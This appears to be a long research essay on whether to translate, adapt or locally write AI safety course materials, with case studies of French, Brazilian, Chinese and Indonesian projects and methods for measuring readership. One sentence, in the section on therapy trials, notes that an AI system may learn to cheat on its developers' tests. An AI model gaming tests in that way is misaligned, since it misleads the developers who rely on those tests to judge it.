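Newspapers in many countries now report on AI risk, so delaying a translation often can't protect readers' first impression of the ideas. The press may already have shaped it, as it did with longtermism in Germany and AI 2027 in China. Press reports may well distort the ideas, as Todd feared, but where such reports already exist, the distortion is a reason to publish something more careful. The movement's attitude to the press has also changed. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, criticized the Centre for Effective Altruism's caution and reported that the Centre's new head of communications seemed to agree with much of the criticism.

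Lock-in is still a concern for individual words. The organizer of the German project warned in *Translating EA Online Content* (2022) that the first translation of a key idea may have very long-lasting effects, but thought that carefully working out about 25 terms was probably enough. That should take weeks or months.

Todd's point about outdated materials applies even more to AI, where introductions go out of date quickly. But as Moss pointed out, the next version will need updating too, so a translator has to weigh waiting for a somewhat better text against leaving readers without a translation for several more years.

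Whether to wait also depends on how many years the translation has to be useful. Suppose a good translation does one unit of good a year, and a bad first impression permanently halves that. Over ten years, publishing now gives 10 units if the first impression is good and 5 if it is bad, while waiting three years to get it right gives 7, so publishing now is better on average unless the chance of a bad first impression is above 60%. If only the next five years matter, because the main decisions about AI will have been made by then, waiting three years gives 2 units, which is less than the 2.5 from publishing now and making a bad first impression.

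These numbers are invented, and a bad start could be worse than I have assumed. If it wiped out all the benefit, publishing now would be better over five years only if the chance of a bad start were below 60%. If a bad start led a government to ban the local group, the case for waiting would be stronger still. People who expect AI to advance quickly should therefore be less willing to wait in France or Brazil, but may still have good reason to be careful in China. Todd's advice to involve local experts holds up best, although a translation may need only two or three good ones rather than a community of 100.

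### Researchers and students who can read some English

The argument for relying on English is that people who read it poorly can't go on to the research, and people who read it well don't need a translation. But many people can read English only slowly, and the extra effort may put them off before they know whether the subject interests them.

Researchers do have to read English sooner or later. Ramírez-Castañeda (2020), in *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, puts the English share of scientific publications at 98%. But reading it can take non-native speakers much longer. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Among those who had published only one paper in English, people from countries with moderate English proficiency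 took about 47% longer than native speakers to read an English paper, and people from countries with low proficiency, including Japan, took about 91% longer.

At that rate, a reading list that takes a British doctoral student 20 hours would take a Japanese student 38. Someone committed to the field would probably put in the extra time, but someone merely curious might not. But the scientists estimated their own reading times, and AI researchers may be more used to English. The survey also included only people who had published in English, so it missed anyone whom English had kept out of science.

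To settle this for researchers, someone could randomly assign doctoral students in machine learning to read the same introduction in English or their own language, then count how many in each group were reading English alignment papers six months later. If the numbers were about the same, English would be enough for them. In a comment on Todd's essay, Ray Taylor suggested a cheaper compromise of translating only the title and summary, so that readers can decide whether the full text is worth the effort.

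There is already a good trial with students, though not of an AI safety course. In *English-medium instruction and impact on academic performance*, Bälter, Kann and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned applicants to English and Swedish versions of an online introduction to programming. All of them had rated their own reading in both languages as at least intermediate, so in theory none needed a translation. Yet 799 of the 1,129 students in the English version (71%) never attempted a module test question, compared with 649 of 1,134 (57%) in the Swedish version. The Swedish group also answered 73% more test questions correctly on average, according to *Worse results and more drop-outs when teaching is in English*, a summary from Chalmers, the university where one of the researchers works.

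The researchers excluded 212 students who had switched versions, but this can't explain the difference in dropout. Even if everyone who left the Swedish version would have dropped out of it, and everyone who left the English version would have stayed, dropout would still have been higher in English, at 66% against 62%. Yet more students switched out of the Swedish version (131) than out of the English one (81), so the language students ask for may not be the one in which they do best.

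This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who can read English don't need translated courses. But the Swedish students worked alone, while AI safety courses often have discussion groups, where a facilitator can explain difficult passages in the local language. Some of the smaller studies that Bälter and colleagues review also found no disadvantage from English. A better test would repeat the trial with an AI safety course and follow both groups into any later reading or training in English. If enough of the Swedish-language group dropped out at that stage to leave the two groups equal in size, translation would only have delayed the dropouts.

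*Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions* suggests that translation would matter less if many Chinese people spoke English, but doubts that they do. Another option is to translate materials for further study as well as introductions. One contributor to the discussion wanted to translate the AGI Safety Fundamentals course before general material on effective altruism. Otherwise, Mandarin speakers who became interested in alignment would find few structured ways to learn about it, although a first Chinese lecture series had recently taken place.

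### Officials and the general public

Officials usually work in their own language and don't need to read the technical papers. Even so, they may not need a translation if their advisers read English. Huang and his co-author Gao Wen, who both advised on Chinese policy, drew on Western work to write about AI risk for Chinese readers. A country with few such advisers may depend more on translations.

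Most countries probably have too few officials working on AI for a useful trial. It would be more practical to ask the people who write ministers' briefings what they read and in which language, and to check what the briefings cite. A translation would add little if the briefings cite the English reports and describe them accurately, but it could help a good deal if they rely mostly on newspaper articles.

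The argument for relying on English is weakest for the general public. A voter in Turkey doesn't need to read research papers to form a view on AI policy, and is unlikely to read a long English introduction first. But Todd's worries about simplification matter most for this audience, because a popular text reaches many people who will never join a discussion group or ask a question. Without a translated explainer, these readers would usually rely on the local news. A fair test would be to give some people a news article about AI risk and others the same article with a translated explainer, then ask both groups a month later to describe the main argument and the main objections to it. If the explainer made no difference, there would be little reason to translate for the public, even if few of them read English.

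## The case for adapting material or writing it locally

People who favor adaptation argue that an English course's examples, laws and advice often mean little to readers elsewhere, even when the translation is accurate. A student in Bogotá who finishes a translated course may know what New York will require of AI developers but not whether Colombia requires anything. In the last week, she may read advice to apply for a fellowship in London or California and still not know what she could do at home.

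An adapter would replace those parts. Supporters of writing material locally would go further and ask someone in Colombia to decide what the course should cover, because even a careful adapter starts from questions that someone in another country thought important.

Psychologists have had a similar argument since the 1990s, because therapists often offer one group a treatment developed for another. *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) describes critics who think that an imported therapy, even after adaptation, neglects matters such as cultural identity and discrimination, and who might prefer to start from the community's own concerns. Literal translation can also fall short. Cognitive behavioral therapy typically teaches assertiveness, and Hall and colleagues write that Chinese has no term for it. A translator can coin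 one, but the patient may not want to become more assertive.

Similar problems could arise with AI safety. An English essay may assume that its readers distrust large technology companies and look to the government to restrain them. Readers who trust their government less than the companies would need a different argument for regulation, which a better translation wouldn't provide.

### Surface and deep adaptation

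In *Cultural sensitivity in public health*, Resnicow, Braithwaite and colleagues (1999) distinguished two levels at which a health message can be adapted. "Surface structure" covers what an audience notices at once, such as the language, people, places, food, music and clothing in a leaflet. "Deep structure" covers the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces behind the behavior that health workers hope to change. The researchers thought that surface changes generally make people more receptive to a message, while deep changes make it matter to them.

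A surface change to an AI course might be moving a story about a biased hiring program from Chicago to São Paulo. A deep change would be to start from why a Brazilian might care about AI risk and what she could do about it when the leading developers are in other countries. The course might then spend less time on how a government can regulate domestic companies and more on what a country can achieve through treaties or as a large buyer of AI.

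By this definition, translation is a surface change. In the imagined Osaka course, replacing only the name of the EU's AI law with the name of Japan's would also be a surface change. Rebuilding the discussion around the Japanese law, which has no fines, would be a deep change because students would learn a different lesson.

Small teams may be able to make only surface changes. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* describes a project to adapt videos about mothers' nutrition. Ideally, the videos would have reflected each place's family structures, economic conditions and gender roles, but the team could change little beyond surface features such as the food, the climate and the communities on screen. People reacted well to the new versions, as Resnicow and colleagues would have predicted, but that doesn't show that they changed what they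 ate.

### What trials of health programs found

Hall and colleagues combined 78 studies of culturally adapted psychological programs, with 13,998 participants. Most of them can't show whether the adaptation helped, because they compared an adapted program with no program or a different one. But in nine studies, the comparison group got the same program without the adaptation.

In those nine, the adapted versions did better by 0.52 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in an adapted program did better than about 70% of the people in the unadapted one. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.15 to 0.90, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 82%. *No implementation without cultural adaptation* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 21 studies that found an advantage of 0.32 standard deviations.

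There are also signs that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Hall and colleagues calculated that it would take 1,055 missing studies that found no effect to make their overall result negligible. But that calculation covers all 78 studies, including those that compared an adapted program with nothing, so it is little reassurance about the nine that matter here.

The nine studies also don't closely match the case of a Spanish or Indonesian AI course. All took place in the United States, mostly with African American, Latino and Asian American participants, so none tested what happens when a program moves to another country. Hall and colleagues also counted the use of another language as one type of adaptation, so where the adapted version was in Spanish and the original in English, the comparison can't separate the benefit of translation from that of changing the content.

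Therapy probably depends more on culture than most of an AI course does. A therapist tries to change how someone feels and behaves, often at home and among relatives, whereas much of an AI course explains how machines work. A system that learns to cheat on its developers' tests does so for the same reasons in Jakarta as in Boston. The therapy results should apply better to the parts of a course about law, public debate and what to do next, because those depend on where the reader lives.

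Adapted programs to prevent mental illness outperformed whatever the comparison group received by only 0.25 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This isn't a strong reason to expect a weak result for courses, even though prevention programs might seem closer to a course because most of their participants aren't ill. Hall and colleagues had expected a smaller effect for prevention because people with few symptoms have little room to improve, and that reason doesn't apply to newcomers to AI safety, who have plenty to learn.

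In *Testing the Dimensions of Cultural Sensitivity in Oral Health Communication*, Singelis, Garcia and Davis (2018) tested pamphlets about oral health for Mexican American mothers. Some pamphlets had images adapted to the mothers' culture, some had adapted written messages, and some had both or neither. The adapted images and the adapted messages each improved how much people remembered. Readers of an AI explainer also need to remember what it says, so this result suggests that adapting the pictures is worth some of the adapter's time.

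It is less clear that more adaptation is better. Fischer, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural challenges for adapting behavioral intervention frameworks*, examined 24 meta-analyses and found that adaptation helped on average, but they found no clear pattern for the extent of adaptation. In *Promising Directions*, a review of programs for people with advanced cancer, programs that adapted more than the language did better only on quality of life. Self-help may be different. In *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders*, programs with more adapted elements tended to have larger effects, though there were few studies. Self-help is the more relevant comparison for someone who reads a course alone, with no facilitator to explain a confusing example.

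Li, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of culturally adapted interventions for common mental disorders*, combined 67 trials with people of Chinese descent, 60 of them in mainland China. They found no difference in effectiveness between adapted imported therapies and therapies rooted in the local culture. The trials often described their adaptations poorly, so a difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is some reason to think that a team with a good English course to adapt doesn't need to write its own.

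### French organizations that often teach in English

CeSIA's work in France is the fullest example of a local group building on an English curriculum. It offers accredited courses at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of the country's leading universities. In its introductory post, CeSIA described these as the only accredited AI safety courses in France. The original syllabus was loosely based on AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's English curriculum, according to a funding application on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants.

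Students at Paris-Saclay can take the course as part of a master's degree. This is arguably a deep adaptation, because it gives students who have to choose some courses anyway a practical reason to choose this one. Even a well-translated website would not do that. By the project's own count, about 100 students a year take the course this way across the two universities.

CeSIA has posted recordings in French on YouTube. They seem to come from a single day of lectures at ENS Ulm. Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, lists that day separately from the seminar he teaches at Paris-Saclay. The seminar's language is unconfirmed.

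The textbook that grew out of the seminar, *AI Safety Atlas* (2024) by Grey, Segerie and colleagues, is in English. In July 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide's December 2025 directory entry, *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), still listed English as the textbook's only language. An English curriculum became a French university course and then an English textbook, which groups in Hungary, India and Norway have since used.

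Most of the known changes have little to do with France. According to the application on Manifund, a typical course assigns a long list of blog posts and papers, each of which requires knowledge from others. Different writers also use different names for the same idea, or similar names for different ones. In groups Grey took part in, he saw half the participants leave by the fourth week, and often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still attended regularly at the end. Participants most often complained that they couldn't keep up. So the Atlas team wrote one continuous text with definitions, a one-page summary of each chapter and a paragraph on each section, and planned to put proofs and code in appendices.

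According to the team's own figure in the application, 90% of participants in ML4Good, a series of bootcamps that Segerie founded, preferred a test version of the textbook to BlueDot's materials. This doesn't show that local content helped. If anything, it suggests that some readers who seem to need adapted material need clearer teaching instead. A Spanish reader who gives up in week four may be struggling because the reading list is badly organized, which would also make it hard for an English reader.

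ML4Good also began in France, in 2022, and by 2025 it had run in Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy (*ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, 2025). ML4Good (2026) advertised four European camps for September and October 2026, all taught in English, although three are in France. The application form for an earlier camp specified that participants would also talk to each other in English.

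English makes sense for a camp of about 20 people from all over Europe. In *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May*, an Indian professional living in Germany describes attending a camp in Lyon. Teaching it in French would probably have excluded participants like this one, but English excludes French people who can't follow eight days of it. The organizers also expect applicants to have already taken a course or read widely, so these camps are a second step for people who have found an introduction elsewhere, often in English.

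ML4Good does adapt the advice it gives and the group of people it brings together. The camps end with career planning and individual mentoring, which can take account of where a participant lives. In ML4Good's *Autumn '26 Re-application* (2026), the organizers tell applicants that each camp serves its own region, partly to build connections there. CeSIA says that the 2024 camp in Brazil started or revived four AI safety groups in Latin America. That number means more if the groups lasted, since a new group can be a few friends with a chat channel.

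CeSIA's most thoroughly French work is outside the classroom. It advised, collaborated with or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos had more than three million views in a month. CeSIA put this at almost 10% of French YouTube users. That assumes every view came from a different person in France, so the true share must be lower, though it could still be large. The YouTuber also already had an audience, whereas people publishing a new translation have to find one.

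### Lectures in China and a course in Indonesia

The first Chinese lecture series on alignment, which Concordia ran around the start of 2022, relied heavily on foreign experts, including Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Paul Christiano, Brian Christian and Jacob Steinhardt, all of whom worked in the United States or Britain. Concordia also translated some alignment texts into Chinese, mainly to publicize the lectures. The organizers were local, but the lectures seem to have covered much the same subjects as a series in California would have.

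Lectures by the researchers themselves may have suited the audience. A Chinese doctoral student in machine learning who wanted to know about Christiano's research would rather hear about it from him than from a local lecturer who had adapted it. The lectures also gave people something to do after reading the translations, which a page of translated essays usually doesn't offer.

The article on AI risk by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues was closer to a local original, although it drew on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They acknowledged that the subject had received relatively little attention in China, and recommended studying the international debate and working out what Chinese policy on artificial general intelligence should contain. A translation of Bostrom could have given Chinese officials the same arguments about risk, but not their own advisers' recommendations on what to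 do next.

AI Safety Indonesia's *Batch 01* announced a remote course on AI safety fundamentals, the first in a professional training program for Indonesians. The course covered key terms and how to identify and reduce risks. The announcement is in English and advertises teaching by "Stanford AI Safety scholars" and guest lectures from industry experts. It is unconfirmed which language the course was taught in, or whether it included Indonesian laws or examples.

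Participants who finish can get a certificate and go on to the next course. For someone with a job, a certificate may be a better reason to enroll than an argument about the future of humanity. The organizers seem to have thought Stanford's name would attract Indonesians too. In a new technical field, some people may trust a famous foreign university more than a local voice, although supporters of locally written material sometimes assume that people prefer the local one.

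### Spanish and Portuguese projects

Horizonte IA, a daily digest of AI news in English, Portuguese and Spanish, changes its content by language more clearly than any of the courses. Its maker built it after attending an ML4Good bootcamp. The English edition leads with the story that matters most worldwide, the Portuguese edition with the one that most affects Portugal, Brazil and Portuguese-speaking Africa, and the Spanish edition with the one that most affects the Spanish-speaking world.

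The lead story in a daily news digest may shape what readers think AI safety is about. Someone who sees a new American model at the top every morning may conclude that the subject concerns only a few companies in California. If the lead story is about a bill in Brazil's Congress, a Brazilian reader can write to her representative about it. But a single Spanish edition is only partly local, because it serves readers in Spain and across Latin America who live under different laws.

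Claude or ChatGPT selects, summarizes and translates the stories from over 50 sources. This lets one person publish every day in three languages. It also leaves the judgment about what matters in Angola or Peru largely to a language model, although local judgment is the main thing adaptation is supposed to add. The maker says the project is at an early stage and has asked for feedback.

The same person is building Radar IA, a weekly briefing that explains each story through an analogy from popular culture. The analogies would have to change from one language to another, since a soap opera that everyone knows in Brazil may mean nothing in Spain. Neither project is a curriculum, so a newcomer would still have to learn the basics elsewhere.

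Osmani (2026) writes AI Safety en Castellano, a Spanish newsletter for people who are new to AI safety or can't read English sources. Osmani found very little rigorous material on the subject in Spanish and no official translations of many foundational texts. Osmani planned to publish weekly for three months in a conversational tone, starting with the basic concepts.

"Very little" may seem unfair to Tlön's Spanish collection, which was already online by then, but a reader who wants a short weekly explanation may not look for it in a large library that is mostly about other subjects. Osmani also gave a reason unrelated to demand, which is that writing in one's own language is a good way to learn. A translator learns from her work too, but she can sometimes translate a sentence without fully understanding it, which is harder to do when explaining an idea from scratch. The risk is that readers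 are learning from someone who is also a beginner.

### What each project changed

The table compares these projects with a typical English introduction. "Unconfirmed" means that there is no firm evidence either way.

| Project | Language | Examples | Law | Exercises | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeSIA's university courses | Recordings in French; seminar unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Workshops and a project | Credit toward a degree |
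| AI Safety Atlas | English | One continuous text replaces a list of readings | EU and US measures, in the plan | Left to each group | Certificates through courses that use it |
| ML4Good | English | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Project of two and a half days | Career planning, mentoring, regional contacts |
| Concordia's lecture series | Some readings in Chinese; lectures unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
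| AI Safety Indonesia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Certificate and a further course |
| Horizonte IA | Portuguese and Spanish, besides English | Lead story varies by language | Only as news | None; a news digest | Unconfirmed |
| AI Safety en Castellano | Spanish | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None; a newsletter | Unconfirmed |

The projects have mostly changed the format and the next steps. The column on law is nearly empty, although foreign laws are one of the main complaints about literal translations. The table may miss some changes, because a good facilitator adapts the material as she talks. If someone in an Atlas group in Oslo asks how a rule applies in Norway, the facilitator may spend ten minutes answering, but the next group won't benefit unless she writes the answer down. CeSIA offers to help groups design their own curricula, so some may have done this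 already.

### Cost, drift and checking

Adaptation takes longer than translation because someone has to find the local law, understand it and rewrite everything that depends on it. But it is usually cheaper than writing original material locally. *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma* says that changing an existing therapy program often takes less time and money than starting from scratch.

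A team can also limit the extra work by adapting only the parts of a course that depend on the country, such as the weeks on governance and careers. The weeks on how AI systems learn and fail should usually need little beyond translation and a few new examples. Suppose, for illustration, that each week of an eight-week course takes 30 hours to translate and another 30 to adapt. Translating the course would take 240 hours, and adapting all of it would bring the total to 480. Adapting only the governance and careers weeks would bring the total to 300, which is 25% more than translation alone.

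Adapted weeks are also harder to keep current than translated ones, because the team has to track local law as well as changes to the source. The plan for the Atlas's governance chapter included the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025. A team that adapts a course for five countries has to track five sets of laws.

Drift from the source is a more serious objection in medicine than in AI safety, where designers of introductory courses have rarely tested the English versions in trials. Hall and colleagues note the concern that changing a tested treatment may weaken its effect and its link to the original evidence. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* goes further and argues that therapists should spread an adapted version only if there is evidence that the original works less well for the group they are treating.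 A team adapting an AI course could still apply this advice by running the translated version once, noting where participants get stuck or lose interest, and adapting those weeks first. The Atlas team did something similar when it revised chapters in response to students' questions.

A bigger danger for AI courses is that an adapter will change the argument. France has strongly supported open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, while CeSIA worries that this will make misuse harder to control. A French adapter might leave that worry out to avoid annoying readers, much as the German translation project passed over the 80,000 Hours article on climate change. An adapter can reasonably change the reasons a course gives for caring about a problem, but dropping a conclusion because readers won't like it leaves them with a less accurate picture of the field, and they can't tell that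 anything is missing.

An adaptation is also harder for readers and funders to check. A bilingual reviewer can check a translation by comparing each paragraph with the source, or by having someone translate it back into English and looking for differences, but in an adaptation some differences are deliberate and the reviewer can't tell which. The adapter could solve most of this problem by listing each change and the reason for it, which might take an hour a week and would also help whoever updates the course later.

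Material written locally has no source text to check it against, so its authors need reviewers who know the subject. El Mhamdi and Hoang looked for some before they finished the manuscript of their AI safety book, which was to appear in French and then in English translation. In an EA Forum post, *Our forthcoming AI safety book*, they set out the book's three main theses in English and asked for comments. A summary like this can't reveal bad examples in the book itself, but it lets people who don't read French object to the argument while the authors can still change it.

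## How much translated materials are used

A translated or adapted course helps only if people use it. Most projects report how much they have produced, such as the number of words or languages, but say little about readers. Those that do count readers usually give a single total, which can make a translation look much better or worse than it is.

### Why view counts mislead

A funder deciding whether to pay for more Portuguese videos might start by comparing the views of an English explainer with those of its Portuguese version. If the English video had 6 million views and the Portuguese one had 300,000, a ratio of 20 to 1, the Portuguese version would look like a failure.

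But far more people speak English. The table corrects for this and then for the age of the videos, since the English video in this example has been online for three years and the Portuguese one for only a year. The view counts are invented and the numbers of speakers are rounded.

| | English | Portuguese | English divided by Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views to date | 6,000,000 | 300,000 | 20 |
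| Speakers | 1.5 billion | 250 million | 6 |
| Views to date per 1,000 speakers | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Views in the first year | 4,000,000 | 300,000 | 13.3 |
| First-year views per 1,000 speakers | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Adjusting for the number of speakers shrinks the gap from a factor of 20 to about 2, but the adjustment is less reliable than it seems. The 1.5 billion English speakers include everyone who learned it as a second language, and many of them couldn't follow a technical explainer. If the funder counts only the 400 million or so native speakers, the English video gets 10 first-year views per 1,000 speakers and the gap rises to a factor of about 8.

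A video's views also depend on its age, so it is better to compare versions at the same age. Dividing by years online doesn't correct for age, because many videos get most of their views soon after release. YouTube shows the public only a running total, so someone has to record each count at the right time. Kurzgesagt, a German animation studio, would be a good subject because it publishes the same explainers, including some on AI, on separate channels in several languages. The pictures and the argument stay the same, so most of the difference in views at the same age should come from the language and each channel's existing audience.

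Promotion is harder to correct for. An English video may go out to a million subscribers on the day it appears, while a new Portuguese channel starts with none. Comparing each video with others on its own channel partly corrects for this. If the AI video got twice the channel's usual number of views in both languages, Portuguese viewers were probably about as interested in the subject as English ones, and the Portuguese total is small mainly because the channel is small.

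View counts also don't measure how many people would have watched without the translation. Suppose 200,000 of the English video's first-year views came from Portuguese speakers who preferred the original or never found the translation, and 100,000 of the translation's 300,000 views came from people who would otherwise have watched in English. Portuguese speakers then watched the explainer 500,000 times in all, or two views per 1,000 speakers, which isn't far below the English rate. But the translation added only 200,000 of those views, so a funder who credits it with all 300,000 overestimates its effect by half.

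### BlueDot's courses in Portuguese

The best-documented attempt to translate whole AI safety courses comes from Brazil. In *Support to translate BlueDot Impact's AI alignment curriculum into (Br) Portuguese*, a funding application on Manifund, Luan Marques explained that he and Fernando Moreno, who runs the Brazilian careers site 80.000 Horas, had already translated BlueDot's governance curriculum. A study group at the University of São Paulo's Ribeirão Preto campus had used the translation. Marques was seeking funds to translate the alignment curriculum, about 177,000 words long. He had BlueDot's permission, and for 57 of the 64 pieces he had either an author's consent or a suitable license.

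He also planned for the texts to be used in courses. The Brazilian effective altruism community intended to start an online governance course modeled on BlueDot's, and later one on alignment. University groups could use the translations too.

Marques asked likely readers what they thought, which few translation projects seem to do. Of the 12 people who regularly attended a study group at the Getúlio Vargas Foundation, a university in Rio de Janeiro, four said translated material would improve their understanding by 50% and four said 10%. If the other four expected no benefit, the average expected improvement is 20%.

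These were guesses about texts that didn't exist yet, and nobody defined what 50% more understanding would mean. The survey may have missed those who would gain most, because people whose English was too weak for the readings had probably stopped coming or never joined. It may also have overstated the benefit, because it is easy to say that a free translation would help and then not read it.

The Rio group chose to take the alignment course in English, with some help from machine translation. Only the governance course existed in Portuguese at that point, so this choice doesn't show that the members could do without Portuguese. The organizers had a strong technical background and knew little about governance, and they seem to have cared more about the subject than about the language.

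Renan Araujo, who had a small budget for grants on Manifund, supported the project despite some doubts. He expected most people who would take such a course to read English fairly well, and thought BlueDot might update the curriculum often. He became more favorable because of the survey and because new study groups at top Brazilian universities were a well-defined audience. Marques also worried about updates, and warned that the survey might not apply to people who would take an online course, in which case a translation might have little effect. He went ahead with $3,000, much less than he had asked for.

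He finished in early June 2024, and the alignment curriculum went online for free on 80.000 Horas, where the governance curriculum already was. By then, it had lost most of its expected users. The online course hadn't started, the Ribeirão Preto group seemed to be inactive, and the Rio group wasn't sure how it would continue the next semester. Marques wrote that he had few good prospects for using the material in the coming months. But he also reported that a dormant group at the University of São Paulo's main campus was starting up again and had expressed interest, and that about 200 people had come to a Brazilian effective altruism conference where AI safety was a main subject.

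The Ribeirão Preto group was probably ALAI-USP, which held an AI alignment hackathon in December 2023. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* reports that the group then had 30 active members and 20 alumni of its AI safety fellowship. Marques gave no page views or completions for the Portuguese governance text, so those 20 alumni are the closest available count of its readers, if all of them studied from it. Usage figures also depend heavily on what a project counts. For example, the hackathon had 52 registrations, 30 participants and three submitted projects, and its organizers reported an impact on more than 50 people.

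The Rio group is almost certainly impactRIO, which lasted longer. By its own count, 26 people had completed at least one of its three fellowships by mid-2024, and nine had changed their career plans to work on AI risks. All three fellowships drew on BlueDot's curricula. The one on governance took place after the Portuguese governance text was online, but it is unconfirmed whether the group used that text.

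Some members of impactRIO named the language barrier among the least valuable parts of the fellowships. Others complained that the readings were too long, and the organizers noticed that many people weren't doing them. Portuguese texts might have helped, but someone who skips a long reading in English may also skip it in Portuguese. One member was grateful that the organizers had put the content and technical terms into more accessible language, so the facilitators may already have been giving some of the help a translation would.

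We can't conclude from these two groups that English works better. The university in Rio withdrew its support for impactRIO in 2024, apparently for reasons unrelated to the language of the readings, and the group carried on unofficially. Its director, João Lucas Duim, still says in an undated profile that he leads it. Student groups often depend on two or three organizers and can close when those people graduate, however good the materials are.

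There is no public sign that the Portuguese online course began. Manifund shows no update from Marques after June 2024. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a more recent survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, lists two Brazilian organizations, AI Safety Brazil and CEGIA, among the active groups, but does not list such a course. It also reports that Condor Camp, one of the region's two best-known programs for newcomers, has closed. Marques had cited the related Condor Initiative, which ran an introductory course on effective altruism, as evidence that the Brazilian community could teach. The region's largest community is now in Buenos Aires, where a group with a couple of hundred members runs in-person courses with BlueDot, but a Portuguese translation is of limited use there.

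BlueDot has also changed its courses since then, as Marques and Araujo feared. A new Brazilian group could still learn a good deal from the 2024 translation, but it would be studying a different course from the one BlueDot now promotes.

This project avoided several common problems because it had a capable translator, permission for most of the readings and an apparent audience, but it had no course with a start date. A translator in this position could ask the group to name a facilitator and schedule its first session before starting on 177,000 words, or could translate the first two weeks of readings and continue only if people attend. Neither would guarantee that the group lasts, but either would make it less likely that the group has disbanded by the time the translation is finished.

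### Figures from other courses and sites

Other AI safety translations have even less published evidence of use. Tlön has announced how many words it has translated into Spanish, but not how many people have read them. The Italian and Japanese introductory courses on the EA Forum have no public enrolment or completion figures. The one full Chinese translation of AI 2027 had 105 views when someone checked, but its publisher may have done nothing to promote it.

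General AI courses publish more usage figures. Coursera, an online course platform, lists 7,908 enrolments for *IA Para Todos (Português)*, a six-hour beginners' course taught by Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in the field. A Portuguese course on AI safety without a famous teacher or a large platform would probably attract fewer people, at least at first. Enrolling also doesn't mean that someone watched the first lecture. Ng's course has 26 ratings, about one for every 300 enrolments, but most people who finish a course don't rate it, so we can't infer from the ratings how many finished.

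Dividing the Portuguese enrolments by those for the English original would raise the same problems as with videos. A Brazilian who takes the English course because she wants it on her CV counts as an English enrolment, and so does one who takes it with Portuguese subtitles. Someone who enrols in both versions counts twice.

A large enrollment total may have nothing to do with a translation. On 2 July 2026, Cetic.br's *Free online course on AI and Digital Transformation in Government* (2026) announced the Portuguese version of a UNESCO and University of Oxford course for civil servants. Cetic.br, the Brazilian research center that translated it, said that the course already had over 30,000 enrollees from 192 countries. That figure doesn't show demand for the Portuguese version, which had only just come out.

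If UNESCO published monthly enrolments from Brazil for the year before July 2026 and the year after, a large and lasting rise would suggest that the translation had brought people in. A brief rise would be weaker evidence, because the translation was launched at a national forum on public procurement, which would have drawn attention to the course in any language. Enrolments from Mexico over the same months would help show how much Brazil's would have grown without a translation.

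The best evidence on courses is still the Swedish programming trial, in which fewer students dropped out of the Swedish version than the English one. Supporters of translation also hope it will attract people who would never have applied in English, but the trial couldn't measure that because its students had already applied.

### Dubbed videos

Video platforms have far more data on use. When YouTube began letting thousands more creators add dubbed audio tracks in early 2023, it published results from the small group that had tested the feature. In January, over 15% of watch time on the testers' videos came from views in a language other than the video's main one. YouTube makes money from advertising and wanted more creators to start dubbing, so it had a reason to choose flattering figures.

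The 15% is the dubbed tracks' share of the testers' watch time, not the increase that dubbing caused. YouTube automatically plays the track that matches a viewer's preferred language, so a Brazilian who had watched a channel in English for years could start watching its Portuguese dub without choosing to. If all the dubbed viewing was new, dubbing raised the testers' watch time by about 18%. If half of it came from people who would otherwise have watched the original, the increase was about 8%. Even an 8% increase would be worthwhile for a channel that can dub cheaply.

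The testers were also unusual because they included MrBeast, an American entertainer with over 130 million subscribers who had dubbed his most popular videos into 11 languages. If YouTube pooled the testers' watch time, his channel may account for much of the result. Viewers watched more than 2 million hours of dubbed video a day that January, and the testers had uploaded just over 3,500 videos with dubbed tracks, so each video averaged around 570 hours a day. At that rate, a ten-minute explainer on AI would get the equivalent of more than a million complete views a year, which no small channel should expect.

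YouTube's *From X Factor to Jamie Oliver* (2024) has further success stories and similar gaps. It reports that the chef Jamie Oliver's dubbed tracks gained "three times more views", but not what this is compared with. Fremantle, the company behind *The X Factor*, had almost 6 million plays of its dubbed tracks. That is a small number for a company with over 241 million subscribers, about one play for every 40 of them. But Fremantle may have dubbed only a small part of its catalog, so the figure doesn't show that dubbing failed.

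Oliver's team chose its languages by looking at where people were already watching from and what they wanted to see, then started with Spanish and Portuguese. An AI safety channel like Rational Animations could do the same with its own data before paying a narrator. However, this would favor languages whose speakers already cope with English videos, and people who can't follow English wouldn't show up in the data.

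Putting several audio tracks on one video also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much each translation is used. A separate Portuguese channel has its own public view count, but a video with ten tracks shows only one total. The creator can see the views by language, and a funder that pays for dubbing could reasonably ask the creator to publish them.

### A trial of translation itself

Nobody seems to have tested whether translating an AI safety course changes how many people finish it or what they learn. Rose ruled out comparing languages, but course organizers could randomly assign people within a single language.

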